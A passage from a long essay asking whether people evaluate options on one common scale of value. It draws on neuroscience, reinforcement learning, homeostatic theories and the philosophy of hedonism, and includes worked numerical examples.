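Range adaptation allows for a common scale within a day but not between days, much as marking on a curve lets a teacher compare pupils within a class but not between classes. Shi explains that chosen value cells adapt to the largest range of values on offer, whichever juice it belongs to, so grape and apple remain comparable. But the same firing rate stands for different values on different days. An internal evaluation of how good things are should distinguish a day of good options from a day of bad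 ones, and these cells can't do that by themselves. Another part of the brain might keep a more lasting record, but the recordings don't show that one does.

Logan Cross's doctoral dissertation describes a similar pattern in people. Several prefrontal regions used the same code for the value of a bundle as for that of a single item, which is consistent with a common scale. But when bundles and single items appeared in a mixed order, the code quickly readjusted to each kind instead of placing them all on one absolute scale.

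Individual neurons aren't permanently assigned to particular goods either. In another experiment that Shi describes, monkeys chose between juices A and B, and then between two new juices, C and D. Neurons that had responded to A now responded to C. Offer value cells still encoded offer value, so the circuit kept its organization when the juices changed.

### Changing the activity to change the choice

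Recordings can't show that these neurons affect choices. Their firing might correlate with value only because valuable things attract attention, or because the animal prepares to move towards them. To find out, researchers have to alter the firing and see whether the choices change.

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues tested whether passing an electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex changed monkeys' choices. In their first experiment, a monkey saw two offers in turn, such as two drops of grape juice and six drops of peppermint tea, for half a second each. On roughly half the trials, the experimenters applied a current of at least 100 microamps during one of the offers. In 29 sessions they applied it during the first offer, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. In 25 other sessions they applied it during the second offer, and choices shifted towards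 the first and became more variable. Shi thinks the current disrupted the evaluation of whichever offer the monkey was seeing and, during the second offer, the comparison as well.

A strong current might disrupt a decision in many ways, so the second experiment is more informative. It used a weaker current, 50 microamps, to raise the values instead of disrupting them. Neurons for the two juices lie side by side, so an electrode can't stimulate one group without the other. The experimenters used range adaptation to work around this.

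As an invented example, suppose the cells for each juice fire at 0 to 20 spikes a second. In one session, offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 10, and offers of juice B from 0 to 4. Two extra spikes a second then correspond to one extra unit of value for A but only 0.4 of a unit for B. A current that adds two spikes a second to both groups of cells should therefore make the monkey favour the juice with the wider range, which here is A.

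The monkeys' choices shifted in the predicted direction. Across sessions, the size of the shift correlated with the difference between the two ranges, at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. That difference accounts for about 28% of the variation in the first monkey's shifts and 8% in the second's. The effects are modest, but a general disturbance probably wouldn't favour whichever juice had the wider range.

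The result also implies that the brain converts the two groups' firing rates into common units before or while comparing them. If it compared the raw rates, adding the same number of spikes to both groups would make no difference. The experiment is good evidence that offer value cells influence choices, but it doesn't show where the common scale is.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off neurons in the corresponding region of the mouse brain. The relative value the mice placed on different juices then changed erratically, and their choices became more variable. A 2022 study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering their values.

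Other experiments that damaged or switched off the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes. Researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with these regions affects decisions too. Several regions could share a common scale, but finding a value signal in each doesn't show that they all use the same units.

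Even some researchers who think the brain computes values say they don't know how. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2025) write in *From Building Blocks of Valuation to Compositionality in Multitasking* that the basic computations are poorly understood. One of their open questions is how the brain multiplies the size of a reward by its probability.

### People with damage to the frontal lobes

Brain damage has provided similar evidence in people. The best-known case is Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After surgery for a brain tumour, Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in everyday life.

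Ilya Sutskever recalled a case much like this in his interview with Patel, without naming the patient. The man had stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. He could still speak well and solve little puzzles, but he made very bad financial decisions and took hours to decide which socks to wear. Patel suggested that he had lost something like a value function. Sutskever concluded that maybe "the value function of humans is modulated by emotions in some important way". This is weaker than saying people have only one value function, since emotions could modulate several.

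The sock example is also ambiguous. Most people's socks are about equally good, so even a perfect scale would do little to help them choose. An ordinary person notices that the choice doesn't matter and grabs a pair. A man who spends hours on it might have lost his sense of what each pair is worth, or he might have lost whatever makes other people stop deliberating.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes had less consistent preferences. The damage could have made a common scale less reliable. But if Walasek and Brown are right that people have no universal scale and can compare options only with respect to a covering value, the damage could instead have made people switch between covering values more often, which would also make their preferences less consistent.

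Researchers also disagree about which region is responsible. Shi argues that some early studies of ventromedial damage may have been misleading because the damage extended into the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex. He thinks the ventromedial region may not be involved in economic choices at all, although imaging studies have often found value signals there.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out values when it needs to, but they doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't have to know how much either is worth. A very thirsty person might take the orange, and a person who needs to get somewhere will take the car.

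The idea that people choose by an internal measure of value is often traced to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain a puzzle about gambling. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the game's average payout:

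(1/2 × $1) + (1/4 × $2) + (1/8 × $4) + … = $0.50 + $0.50 + $0.50 + …

The average payout is therefore infinite, but people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that each extra dollar adds less subjective value than the one before. If subjective value is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $2. Hayden and Niv object that a value curve that levels off quickly enough to fit people's choices in this game fails to predict their other choices. They say simple rules of thumb fit better.

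One such rule, the priority heuristic, also predicts the common pattern in Allais's pair of choices, which no assignment of utilities can fit, and it does so without giving any gamble an overall value. A person following the rule compares the worst prizes first. In the first choice, these are $0 and $2,400, which are so far apart that the person takes the safe option. In the second choice, the worst prize is $0 either way, so the person compares the chances of getting it. Those chances, 67% and 66%, are too close to matter, so the person compares the best prizes and takes the risky option, because $2,500 is more than $2,400.

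A brain that chose by rules like this could still contain signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv compare it to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to the sun. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, before returning to advertise the site. The scouts then compete to recruit supporters until one site wins. Their signals correlate weakly with a site's overall quality, although no scout has worked it out. The common-currency hypothesis requires the brain to value each option before comparing them. The swarm has no such step, even if the number of supporters is a common scale, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue.

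Neurons that seem to represent value might instead represent which option is present. Most experiments use only a few options, so some neurons that respond to particular options will by chance respond most to the best and least to the worst. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship to value. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) review evidence that neurons there and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of value, features of the outcome and the current state of the task.

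Hayden and Niv propose a test that could distinguish whether neurons encode an offer's value or its identity. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together much as they respond to a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. They knew of no one who had tried this. Neurons that responded only to the volume of juice would also pass the test, so combining different goods, as Shizgal and Conover did in a study of rats' behaviour, would be more revealing.

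Researchers can measure value only through preferences, and different ways of measuring preferences give different answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up in a value function. Directing people's attention to one item can also change what they prefer, along with activity in their orbitofrontal cortex. Hayden and Niv count this as evidence against a value signal, because extra attention shouldn't change what an item is worth. But the single-function claim is about how much the person values the item, and attention may have changed that.

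### Learning what to do

Hayden and Niv propose instead that people and animals often learn what to do without learning how much each option is worth. They illustrate this with a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in the current situation, and the actor stores a tendency to perform each action. The tendency to perform an action goes up when the result is better than the critic's estimate and down when it is worse.

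Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor may always choose the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other choice would bring more juice, but the actor has no record that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two other options lost less often. They then chose between the option that had won less often and the option that had lost less often. Surprisingly, they tended to choose the one that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won. This makes sense if they had learned only what to do, because the option that lost less often was the better of its pair and they were used to choosing it. But people who had stored a value for each option relative to its pair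 would make the same mistake, so the experiment is stronger evidence against absolute values than against values in general.

Actor-critic learning still needs a common scale in the critic, which computes whether an outcome was better than expected. If the outcome includes juice, pain and effort, the critic needs some way to add them together. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency of reward in this sense, although they say that such rewards needn't be as consistent as economic values. Their alternative therefore challenges the idea that the brain uses a common scale when choosing much more than the idea that it uses one when learning.

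### Learned and described options

Palminteri's group later tested the hypothesis by making people compare options they had learned about in different ways. The group's summary, *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, gives the example of choosing between two films. One is by a director whose films the person remembers enjoying, and the other is by an unknown director but has excellent reviews. If the brain converts both kinds of information into values on one scale, the person should have no special difficulty comparing them.

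In nine experiments, participants first learned by trial and error how often some options paid off, then chose between these options and lotteries whose odds they could see. They gave far too little weight to what they had learned from experience. For example, if a symbol had paid off nine times out of ten, someone who underweighted experience might still choose a lottery with a 60% chance of the same prize. The researchers included controls to check that participants hadn't failed to learn, forgotten what they had learned or lacked an incentive to choose well.

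These results are evidence against a scale on which an option has the same value however someone learned about it. They don't rule out a common scale on which values learned from experience count for less. Similarly, a tourist who always underestimates how many pounds a euro is worth will make bad purchases even though she compares all prices in pounds.

### Sripada's defence

The philosopher Chandra Sripada defends the common-currency hypothesis in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*. He considers the objections that some actions bypass value, that very different psychological systems share no scale, and that a common scale can't accommodate irrational choices. He replies that "common currency" covers several different ideas, and that the objections don't apply to all of them.

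He distinguishes a scale people use to decide from a scale they use to learn. Tom might set off on his evening walk without comparing it with anything else, so he would use no scale in deciding. But a scale could still have helped create the habit, if the walks became more automatic because earlier ones had gone well. The actor-critic method fits this description too, since it needs a common measure of reward to learn even though the actor stores no values.

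He also distinguishes a scale for comparing options from a scale at a "meta-level", where whole psychological systems compete. For instance, habit and planning might each assess Ana's evening in its own units, while a common scale determined which system took control. No scale would then need to compare the swim with the dinner directly.

Sripada also distinguishes the mechanistic scales of cognitive science from the representational scales of economics. If someone's preference between two apartments reverses when a third is added to the list, no fixed utility function can represent those choices. But a mechanism in the person's brain could still compare all the apartments on one scale, if each apartment's value depended on which others were on the list.

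These distinctions make the hypothesis easier to defend, but some of the weaker versions don't support the single-function claim. If Ana used a common scale only for learning, she would probably have needed several painful walks before she lost interest in her step count, but her physiotherapist's advice was enough. Explaining this requires something that can revalue a goal in light of new information before she acts on it.

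### Good and bad as separate quantities

The scale people use when they choose may combine two measurements. Many cognitive scientists think that intuitive decisions depend on valence, the goodness or badness that pain, hunger, joy and other feelings have in common. People imagine each option, and the thought feels good or bad to some degree. They generally choose the option that feels best overall, unless it conflicts with goals they already have.

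In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) suggests calling valence a common scale rather than a common currency, because largely separate brain networks process its positive and negative forms. He thinks positive and negative valence are two distinct magnitudes that people can compare and trade off against each other, rather than opposite directions on a single line with zero in the middle.

The difference matters most when an option is both good and bad. Suppose Ana can either go to a wedding, where she looks forward to seeing her sister but dreads seeing her former husband, or stay at home and feel little either way. On a single line, the wedding might score 8 − 8 = 0, the same as staying at home. On Carruthers's view, the wedding would score 8 for good and 8 for bad, while staying at home would score 0 for both. Ana could be indifferent between them on either account, but the separate scores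 would help explain why the wedding feels much more fraught.

They would also allow her preference to change even if her feelings about her sister and her former husband stayed the same. If bad feelings counted slightly more against good ones when she was tired, she would stay at home. The better option by her own evaluation would then depend partly on how heavily she weighed bad feelings against good ones, and something would have to set that weighting.

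## Whether one evaluator or several produce that value

Ana can't both go to the wedding and stay at home, so everything that bears on the choice has to be combined before she acts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that this can happen early or late. An agent can combine its aims into one measure of success and learn what serves that measure, or it can learn separately what serves each aim and settle any conflict just before it acts. A neuroscientist might find a single number in the brain in either case. If the aims were combined early, that number would be one evaluator's estimate. If they were combined late, several evaluators would have produced it together, much as the bidders at a fish auction set the price of crab.

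### A number for every thought

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed account of a single signal. In *Valence & Normativity*, the second essay in his series, he describes someone in bed who thinks "I'm gonna get up". The part of the brain that holds the person's model of the world produces the thought, and another part gives it a valence, a single positive or negative number. If the number is positive, the thought stays and the person probably gets up. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces a different one, most likely about staying in bed. The person can picture both futures equally well, so the choice depends only on the valence.

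In Byrnes's example, the idea of having a sandwich for dinner has positive valence, but he can't act on it directly. His next thought might be to walk to a particular place that sells sandwiches. That thought tends to have positive valence too, because it includes the sandwich, and he can act on it by standing up. The means gets some of its appeal from the end, and this requires no sum like the one in de Font-Reaulx's formula.

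The part that assigns valence learns from experience, like the critic in actor-critic learning. Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its pieces. For example, the valence of the thought of a teddy bear on the bed depends on how the person feels about that bear, teddy bears in general and fuzzy things, weighted by what the person is paying attention to. All these learned valences ultimately derive from innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry.

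So in this model, one learned function produces one final signal, but many innate drives train that function. If hunger, pain and loneliness always had the same weights in training, the critic could learn one consistent evaluation. If the weights varied between occasions, it would learn a blend that matched no fixed set of priorities.

The model also evaluates thoughts about an option rather than the option itself, so one option can have several values. Byrnes's example is a trip to the gym, which is appealing when thought of as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unappealing when thought of as a visit to somewhere loud, cold and smelly. Nothing in the model makes either valence the true value of the trip, and thinking it over just produces more thoughts, each with its own snap valence. A defender of the single-function claim could say that all these valences are rough estimates of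 how good the trip would really be for that person, but that would be an addition to the model.

The account can also look harder to refute than it is, because "valence" can be taken to mean whatever moves a person to act. Everyone then acts on positive valence by definition, and Byrnes accepts that his version of this statement is close to a tautology. But the account also claims that a particular signal in the brain keeps some thoughts and discards others, which could be false. The recordings of value signals in several brain regions neither confirm this claim nor rule it out.

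Sotala locates the value function in a person's concepts. He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which the person has received rewards, and says the good or bad feeling attached to each concept at least partly encodes its value. He points out that such feelings spread. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest going there. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it.

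Sotala also cites a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar value, even when they looked quite different. He takes this as a primitive version of concepts organized by value.

Byrnes assigns a number to a passing thought, while Sotala assigns one to a lasting concept. The two views are fairly compatible, because Byrnes treats a person's liking for a concept as a learned rule of thumb for judging plans that involve it. But Sotala takes the idea of a single value function from reinforcement learning, and his evidence doesn't test whether there is only one. Fear could spread from snakes to zoos just as easily if fear and hunger each had its own value function.

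### Wanting and liking

Sotala mentions a finding that complicates his own definition. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished wanting something (appetite or craving) from liking it (finding it pleasant). The two depend on different brain processes, and some interventions suppress one but not the other.

Experiments with salt show how quickly wanting can change. Rats normally neither want nor like a very salty taste. When they are short of salt, they come to want and like it, and the wanting starts before they have tasted it while deprived. All their memories of the taste are unpleasant, so a value based only on past tastings would keep them away.

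If people can want things without liking them, a defender of the single-function claim has to say whether wanting or liking is the person's evaluation. Wanting better predicts what people do, but choosing it would make an addict's craving part of his evaluation even if he no longer enjoyed the drug. Liking seems closer to how good people find things, but it doesn't always move them to act. Sotala and Byrnes, two of the writers who come closest to the single-function claim, differ on this. Sotala chooses liking, because things that people want without liking seem to him more like compulsions than values, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Byrnes's valence is nearer to wanting. For someone who is cold, going upstairs to fetch a sweater can have positive valence even if they don't enjoy the climb.

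A defender of the single-evaluator view could answer that liking might be part of the feedback from which the evaluator learns, while wanting might be its output. Someone who kept getting a thing and not liking it should then gradually want it less. Cravings that last for years after the pleasure has gone are hard to explain this way, unless something other than pleasure also trains the evaluator.

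### Habit, planning and reflex

Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* describes at least three partly independent systems for choosing actions. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, reviews evidence that these systems rely on partly distinct neural mechanisms. The planning system works out the value of an action by using a model of what leads to what to simulate its consequences. The habitual system stores values learned by trial and error. The reflexive system, which researchers call Pavlovian, produces built-in responses such as approaching food and shrinking from pain.

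*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains that planning can take in new information without much further experience, whereas habit can't. Suppose Ana's usual café changes its baker. Its pastries used to be worth 10 to her and are now worth 2, while the ones across the road are worth 5. If a friend warns her, she can switch that morning by planning. But her habit changes only with what she tastes. If each visit closes a quarter of the gap between the habit's stored value and the value of the latest pastry, the stored value falls from 10 to 8, then 6.5, 5.4 and 4.5. By habit alone, she would switch only after four visits, when the stored value drops below 5.

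Ana's planning and her habit disagree during those four visits, but both are estimates of how much she will enjoy a pastry, and habit is slower to catch up. More generally, according to a passage quoted in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, the three systems could make quite different choices even if they shared "a single, Platonic, utility function for outcomes". Evidence that people have several decision systems is therefore not yet evidence that they have several evaluators in the sense that matters here.

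A disagreement that lasted after both systems had all the relevant information would be better evidence. If Tom had hurt his knee last week, his habit might not have adjusted yet. But if he were still limping round the block a year later, with every walk hurting, an out-of-date estimate would no longer explain why he kept walking.

Reflexes are harder to fit into this picture, because evolution set them in advance. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe them as powerful but inflexible. Psychologists can show this inflexibility with an omission schedule, in which an animal gets its reward only if it holds back its natural response to a signal of reward. Pigeons will peck at a lit key that signals grain, even when each peck cancels the grain. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, added such reflexes to reinforcement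 learning models and let them compete with learned actions in an omission schedule and a maze. They write that the resulting misbehaviour "can be quite debilitating".

The pigeon pecks because it expects grain, and that expectation may be accurate, but it does not evaluate the peck itself. A pigeon could therefore have just one evaluator, with no conflict about what is good, and still act against its own evaluation.

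Something also has to determine which system is in control. *Deciding How To Decide*, by Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, argues that the conflicts between habit and deliberation, fatigue and mental effort, and reflex and learned action are all versions of one dilemma, between a less demanding default and a more demanding way of deciding. Under Sripada's proposal in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, a common scale could settle these conflicts. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that a single currency is unlikely to arbitrate between the systems, although some of them may use one internally.

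### Needs and set points

The rats' sudden appetite for salt makes sense if value depends on what the body lacks. In homeostatic theories, each bodily need has a set point, such as a normal temperature or level of hydration, and an animal's distance from those set points drives it to act. An outcome has value to the extent that it reduces this drive.

A simple version with two needs is

drive = w₁ × (food deficit)² + w₂ × (water deficit)²,

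where the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each need counts. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water, and both weights are 1. Its drive is 16 + 9 = 25. One unit of food would bring the drive down to 9 + 9 = 18, so the food is worth 7. One unit of water would bring it down to 16 + 4 = 20, so the water is worth 5, and the animal should eat. Once it has eaten that unit, its deficits are equal and another unit of food is worth only 5, the same as water.

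If w₂ doubles while the starting deficits, the food and the water stay the same, the drive is 16 + 18 = 34. Food is still worth 7, but a unit of water would bring the drive down to 16 + 8 = 24, so it is worth 10 and the animal should drink. Water is worth more than food whenever w₂ is more than 1.4 times w₁.

The formula gives a single number, but that number could come from one evaluator or several. If the weights stay fixed, or change only for reasons that bear on the animal's needs, such as a heatwave that makes thirst more dangerous, they trade off hunger and thirst consistently and the drive sums up one evaluation. But if w₂ doubles whenever the animal happens to be looking at water, the same formula describes competition between hunger and thirst, with each prevailing on some occasions.

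In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield extend homeostatic theory from bodily needs to goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game gives the player points, but nothing in nature gives an animal a score, so the animal has to work out how good an outcome is. They propose that people learn set points for their goals, and that reward is whatever reduces their overall distance from those set points. For example, taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when an extra hour would pay unusually well.

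Juechems and Summerfield contrast this with a common currency. On their view, the brain keeps different goods on separate dimensions, and decisions follow whichever need is greatest. But their own formula combines the dimensions into one distance. In its simplest form, it raises each deficit to a power k, adds the results and takes the kth root. With deficits of 4 and 3, the choice between food and water depends on k:

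- If k is 1, the distance is 7, and a unit of either food or water reduces it to 6, so the animal has no preference.
- If k is 2, the distance is 5. Food reduces it to about 4.24 and water to about 4.47, so food is better.
- As k grows without limit, the distance approaches the larger deficit alone. Food then reduces it from 4 to 3, while water makes no difference.

"Attend to the greatest need" is therefore the extreme case of a formula that gives every option a single value. Whether this rule is one evaluation or a contest depends on what sets k, just as it depended on what set the weights.

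In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned money for two. People gave about equal weight to the numbers of animals on offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

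The brain activity fits the idea of set points. The choices are less informative because participants earned money by keeping the zoo balanced, so someone who valued only money would have balanced it too. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into one currency limits what the study can show. They also accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as buying shoes on impulse or taking another bite of dessert when already full.

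### One learner for each need

Dulberg and colleagues tested whether an agent does better by merging its needs early or late. They simulated a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent could see only the squares around it and its own internal level of each resource, which fell a little with every step. If it stayed where one resource was plentiful, its level of that resource rose while the others kept falling.

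One agent had a single learner, rewarded for reducing the agent's overall drive. The other, a modular agent, had four learners, each rewarded for regulating its own level. The modular agent added up the four learners' value estimates for each possible move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both agents had roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single learner did better the longer it spent making partly random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner benefited from the exploration the others caused. When the agent looked for food, the learner responsible for water also learned about places it would never have sent the agent.

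Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, far above its set point of 5. The single learner became worse at managing the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent was hardly affected. A later paper from the group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in several environments and that modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew.

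The reward formula may partly explain the result with the fixed level. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. If all four levels are one unit off, correcting one of them reduces this drive by about 0.27. If the fourth level is stuck 15 units off, the same correction reduces it by only about 0.002, so the single learner had almost no reward for looking after the other levels. A separate learner still earned a full point for the same correction, because with only one need the formula reduces to the squared deviation. A fairer comparison would base the single learner's reward on the sum of the squared deviations, as in the food and water example.

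In the 2022 simulations, the modular agent chose actions by adding the four learners' values, so those values still had to be on a common scale. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this research, describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action, but in these simulations they competed only through that sum. Whether such a sum counts as one evaluation depends on what each learner assumes about the future.

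Suppose an animal stands at a fork, with food to the left and water to the right, and has time for only one trip. It could also wait, which would make either trip slightly less valuable. Each learner assumes that it will be in charge from the next step onwards:

| | Food learner | Water learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Go right | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Waiting has the highest total, 10, because it counts both a trip to the food and a trip to the water, although the animal can make only one of them. The 10 is therefore not the value of any future that could happen. If nothing changed, the animal would stand at the fork forever.

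If both learners predicted what the animal would really do, the problem would disappear. Suppose it will go left after waiting. Waiting is then worth 6 for food and nothing for water, so the animal should go left at once. In general, when all the learners predict the results of the same course of action, their values add up to exactly what a single learner with the combined reward would estimate. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that separate learners can reach the best overall behaviour if they predict in this way, but can fall short of it if each assumes it will be in control. Each of Dulberg and colleagues' learners assumed it would be in control, and they still did well, so the resulting errors don't always prevent good performance.

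Several learners can amount to one evaluator if their rewards combine at fixed rates and their predictions agree. Brain recordings that showed separate circuits for food and water therefore wouldn't be enough to establish whether an animal has one evaluator or several. Researchers would also need to know whether the value of food in one circuit depended on what the animal was about to do to get water.

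### Values that come and go with the situation

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, explains people's values without a central evaluator. Suppose a toddler happens to grab a cup of juice, and the taste of sugar triggers an innate reward. The reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing just beforehand, such as making her reach for a cup she could see. After many such episodes, she is disposed to seek out juice in similar situations. Pope and Turner call a disposition like this a shard. As the child learns more, the shard begins to make her favour plans that lead to juice, such as going to the kitchen. An adult has many shards, and different situations activate different ones.

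Shard theory fits people whose priorities seem to change with their surroundings. A woman might haggle over a pound at the market but never check the bill when she is out with friends. A single value function could produce the same behaviour if it took into account who she was with. Byrnes's model is also close to shard theory here, since it adds up many learned valences, and attention determines which of them count.

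The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict if she comes to believe that she has been worrying too much about money. If one evaluator applies her view of money everywhere, she should relax at the market, when she books a holiday and when she pays the plumber. If her thrift consists of separate shards, she may have to unlearn it in one setting after another. A mixture would not be surprising, since she can apply a new belief immediately when she plans, while habits take practice to change.

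Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms never combine their values into a single utility. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism that substitutes for natural selection. For example, taste makes an animal spit out a bitter berry, whereas natural selection would eliminate animals that ate poison. Evolution added further selectors, so that an animal could feel the pain of a thorn and, later, foresee it and walk round the bush. According to Heylighen, these selectors work on different parts of a problem and over different periods, and people resolve conflicts between them through something like a discussion.

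Heylighen supports this by noting how hard it would be to list every consideration that matters in buying a product, score each one and weight it correctly. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write down a person's utility function, but a brain might weigh considerations that its owner couldn't list. His own account of deliberation also seems to reintroduce a single scale. He compares the futures a person imagines to a landscape of attractive and repulsive outcomes, from which the person picks a goal that scores high. If outcomes can score higher or lower overall, something has combined the selectors' separate results.

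### Signals that train the evaluator

A single evaluator needs consistent feedback, and neuroscientists' usual candidate for carrying it is dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the standard account, dopamine neurons signal δ, the difference between what an animal found and what it expected. If they all sent the same δ, they could train one value function for everything, but recordings have shown more variety in their signals.

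In 2019, Ben Engelhard and colleagues published recordings of more than 300 dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Different groups of neurons carried information about different things, such as the mouse's position and movements, as well as about reward. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how large a reward has to be before it counts as better than expected. They proposed that some neurons use optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones, so that together they represent the whole range of rewards an animal might get. This variation in predictions is compatible with a single evaluator, because all the neurons still carry information about one quantity.

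In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a more troublesome dopamine signal in one part of the mouse striatum, which tracked how unexpected an action was in a given situation rather than how rewarding it turned out to be. They argue that this signal strengthens the animal's tendency to repeat whatever it has usually done in that situation. If people have a similar signal, Tom's 900 evening walks could have strengthened his habit whether or not they did him any good. The pull he feels at eleven at night would then come partly from a process that doesn't evaluate anything.

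## What goals would be proxies for

The step count Ana gave up was a proxy for her health. If her health is a proxy too, it must stand for something else. The obvious candidates are pleasure, the brain's reward signal and the goals people acquire during their lives. De Font-Reaulx rejects the last two in favour of basic value, which people estimate but never observe directly.

In Hume's example, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy to avoid pain, but he has no further reason for wanting to avoid pain. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, explains why every chain of reasons must end in such a desire, which he calls ultimate. If every desire came from a belief and a further desire, the chain would go back forever or run in a circle. This argument doesn't show how many ultimate desires a person has, or whether she can name them.

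### Pleasure

Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and relief from their own pain. If they are right, Ana wants health, money and her sister's company only because she believes they will make her feel better. These goals would all be proxies for one thing, though she could easily name it.

The clergyman Joseph Butler objected in his 1726 sermons that pleasure usually depends on wanting something else first. For example, a hungry person enjoys a meal because she has an appetite for food, and someone enjoys praise because he wants esteem. Butler concluded that these desires are for the food and the esteem themselves, and that pleasure is a by-product of getting them.

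A hedonist can accept that the desire comes before the pleasure but reply that the desire may itself have come from wanting pleasure. Someone might take up birdwatching because she expects to enjoy it. She has to care about birds before a rare warbler can thrill her, but she came to care about them because she wanted to enjoy herself. Also, some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, need no earlier desire.

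The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a different objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life. If they wanted only pleasant experiences, they would seem to have no reason to refuse.

Hedonists can reply that the thought of the tank is unpleasant now, which is enough to put people off. But this changes the theory, because a person who chooses whatever is most pleasant to think about may not be aiming at pleasure. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. A grandfather might take pleasure in imagining that his grandchildren will be safe long after his death. On this theory, his pleasure is part of wanting their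 safety, but what he wants is still their safety.

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used an evolutionary argument to try to settle whether altruism exists. Brunero (2002) explains in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* that they thought social psychology had failed to prove it does, because a hedonist can always suggest some hidden psychological benefit to the helper. They therefore asked whether natural selection would have been more likely to give parents altruistic or hedonistic motives.

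Suppose a child is ill. An altruistic mother wants the child to get better for its own sake, so she looks for the best way to help. A hedonistic mother needs an extra step. Stich says she might expect to feel bad later if she doesn't help, or she might feel bad already and believe that helping will make the feeling stop. Sober and Wilson concentrate on the second possibility. For it to work, the child's illness has to distress her reliably, and strongly enough that she doesn't choose another pleasure, such as eating ice cream, over helping. They argue that the altruistic design was just as available to evolution, used no more energy and would have failed less often, so natural selection probably favoured it.

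Stich points out that fear and disgust also depend on beliefs triggering feelings. Evolution could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, but it gave them fear. He also suggests that a mother could have a built-in belief that helping her child will make her feel better, held so deeply that no evidence would change it. A hedonist with such a belief might care for her child as reliably as an altruist would. Garson (2016) replies in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* that her motivation would still have more parts that could go wrong, and that even small differences in reliability can matter over many generations.

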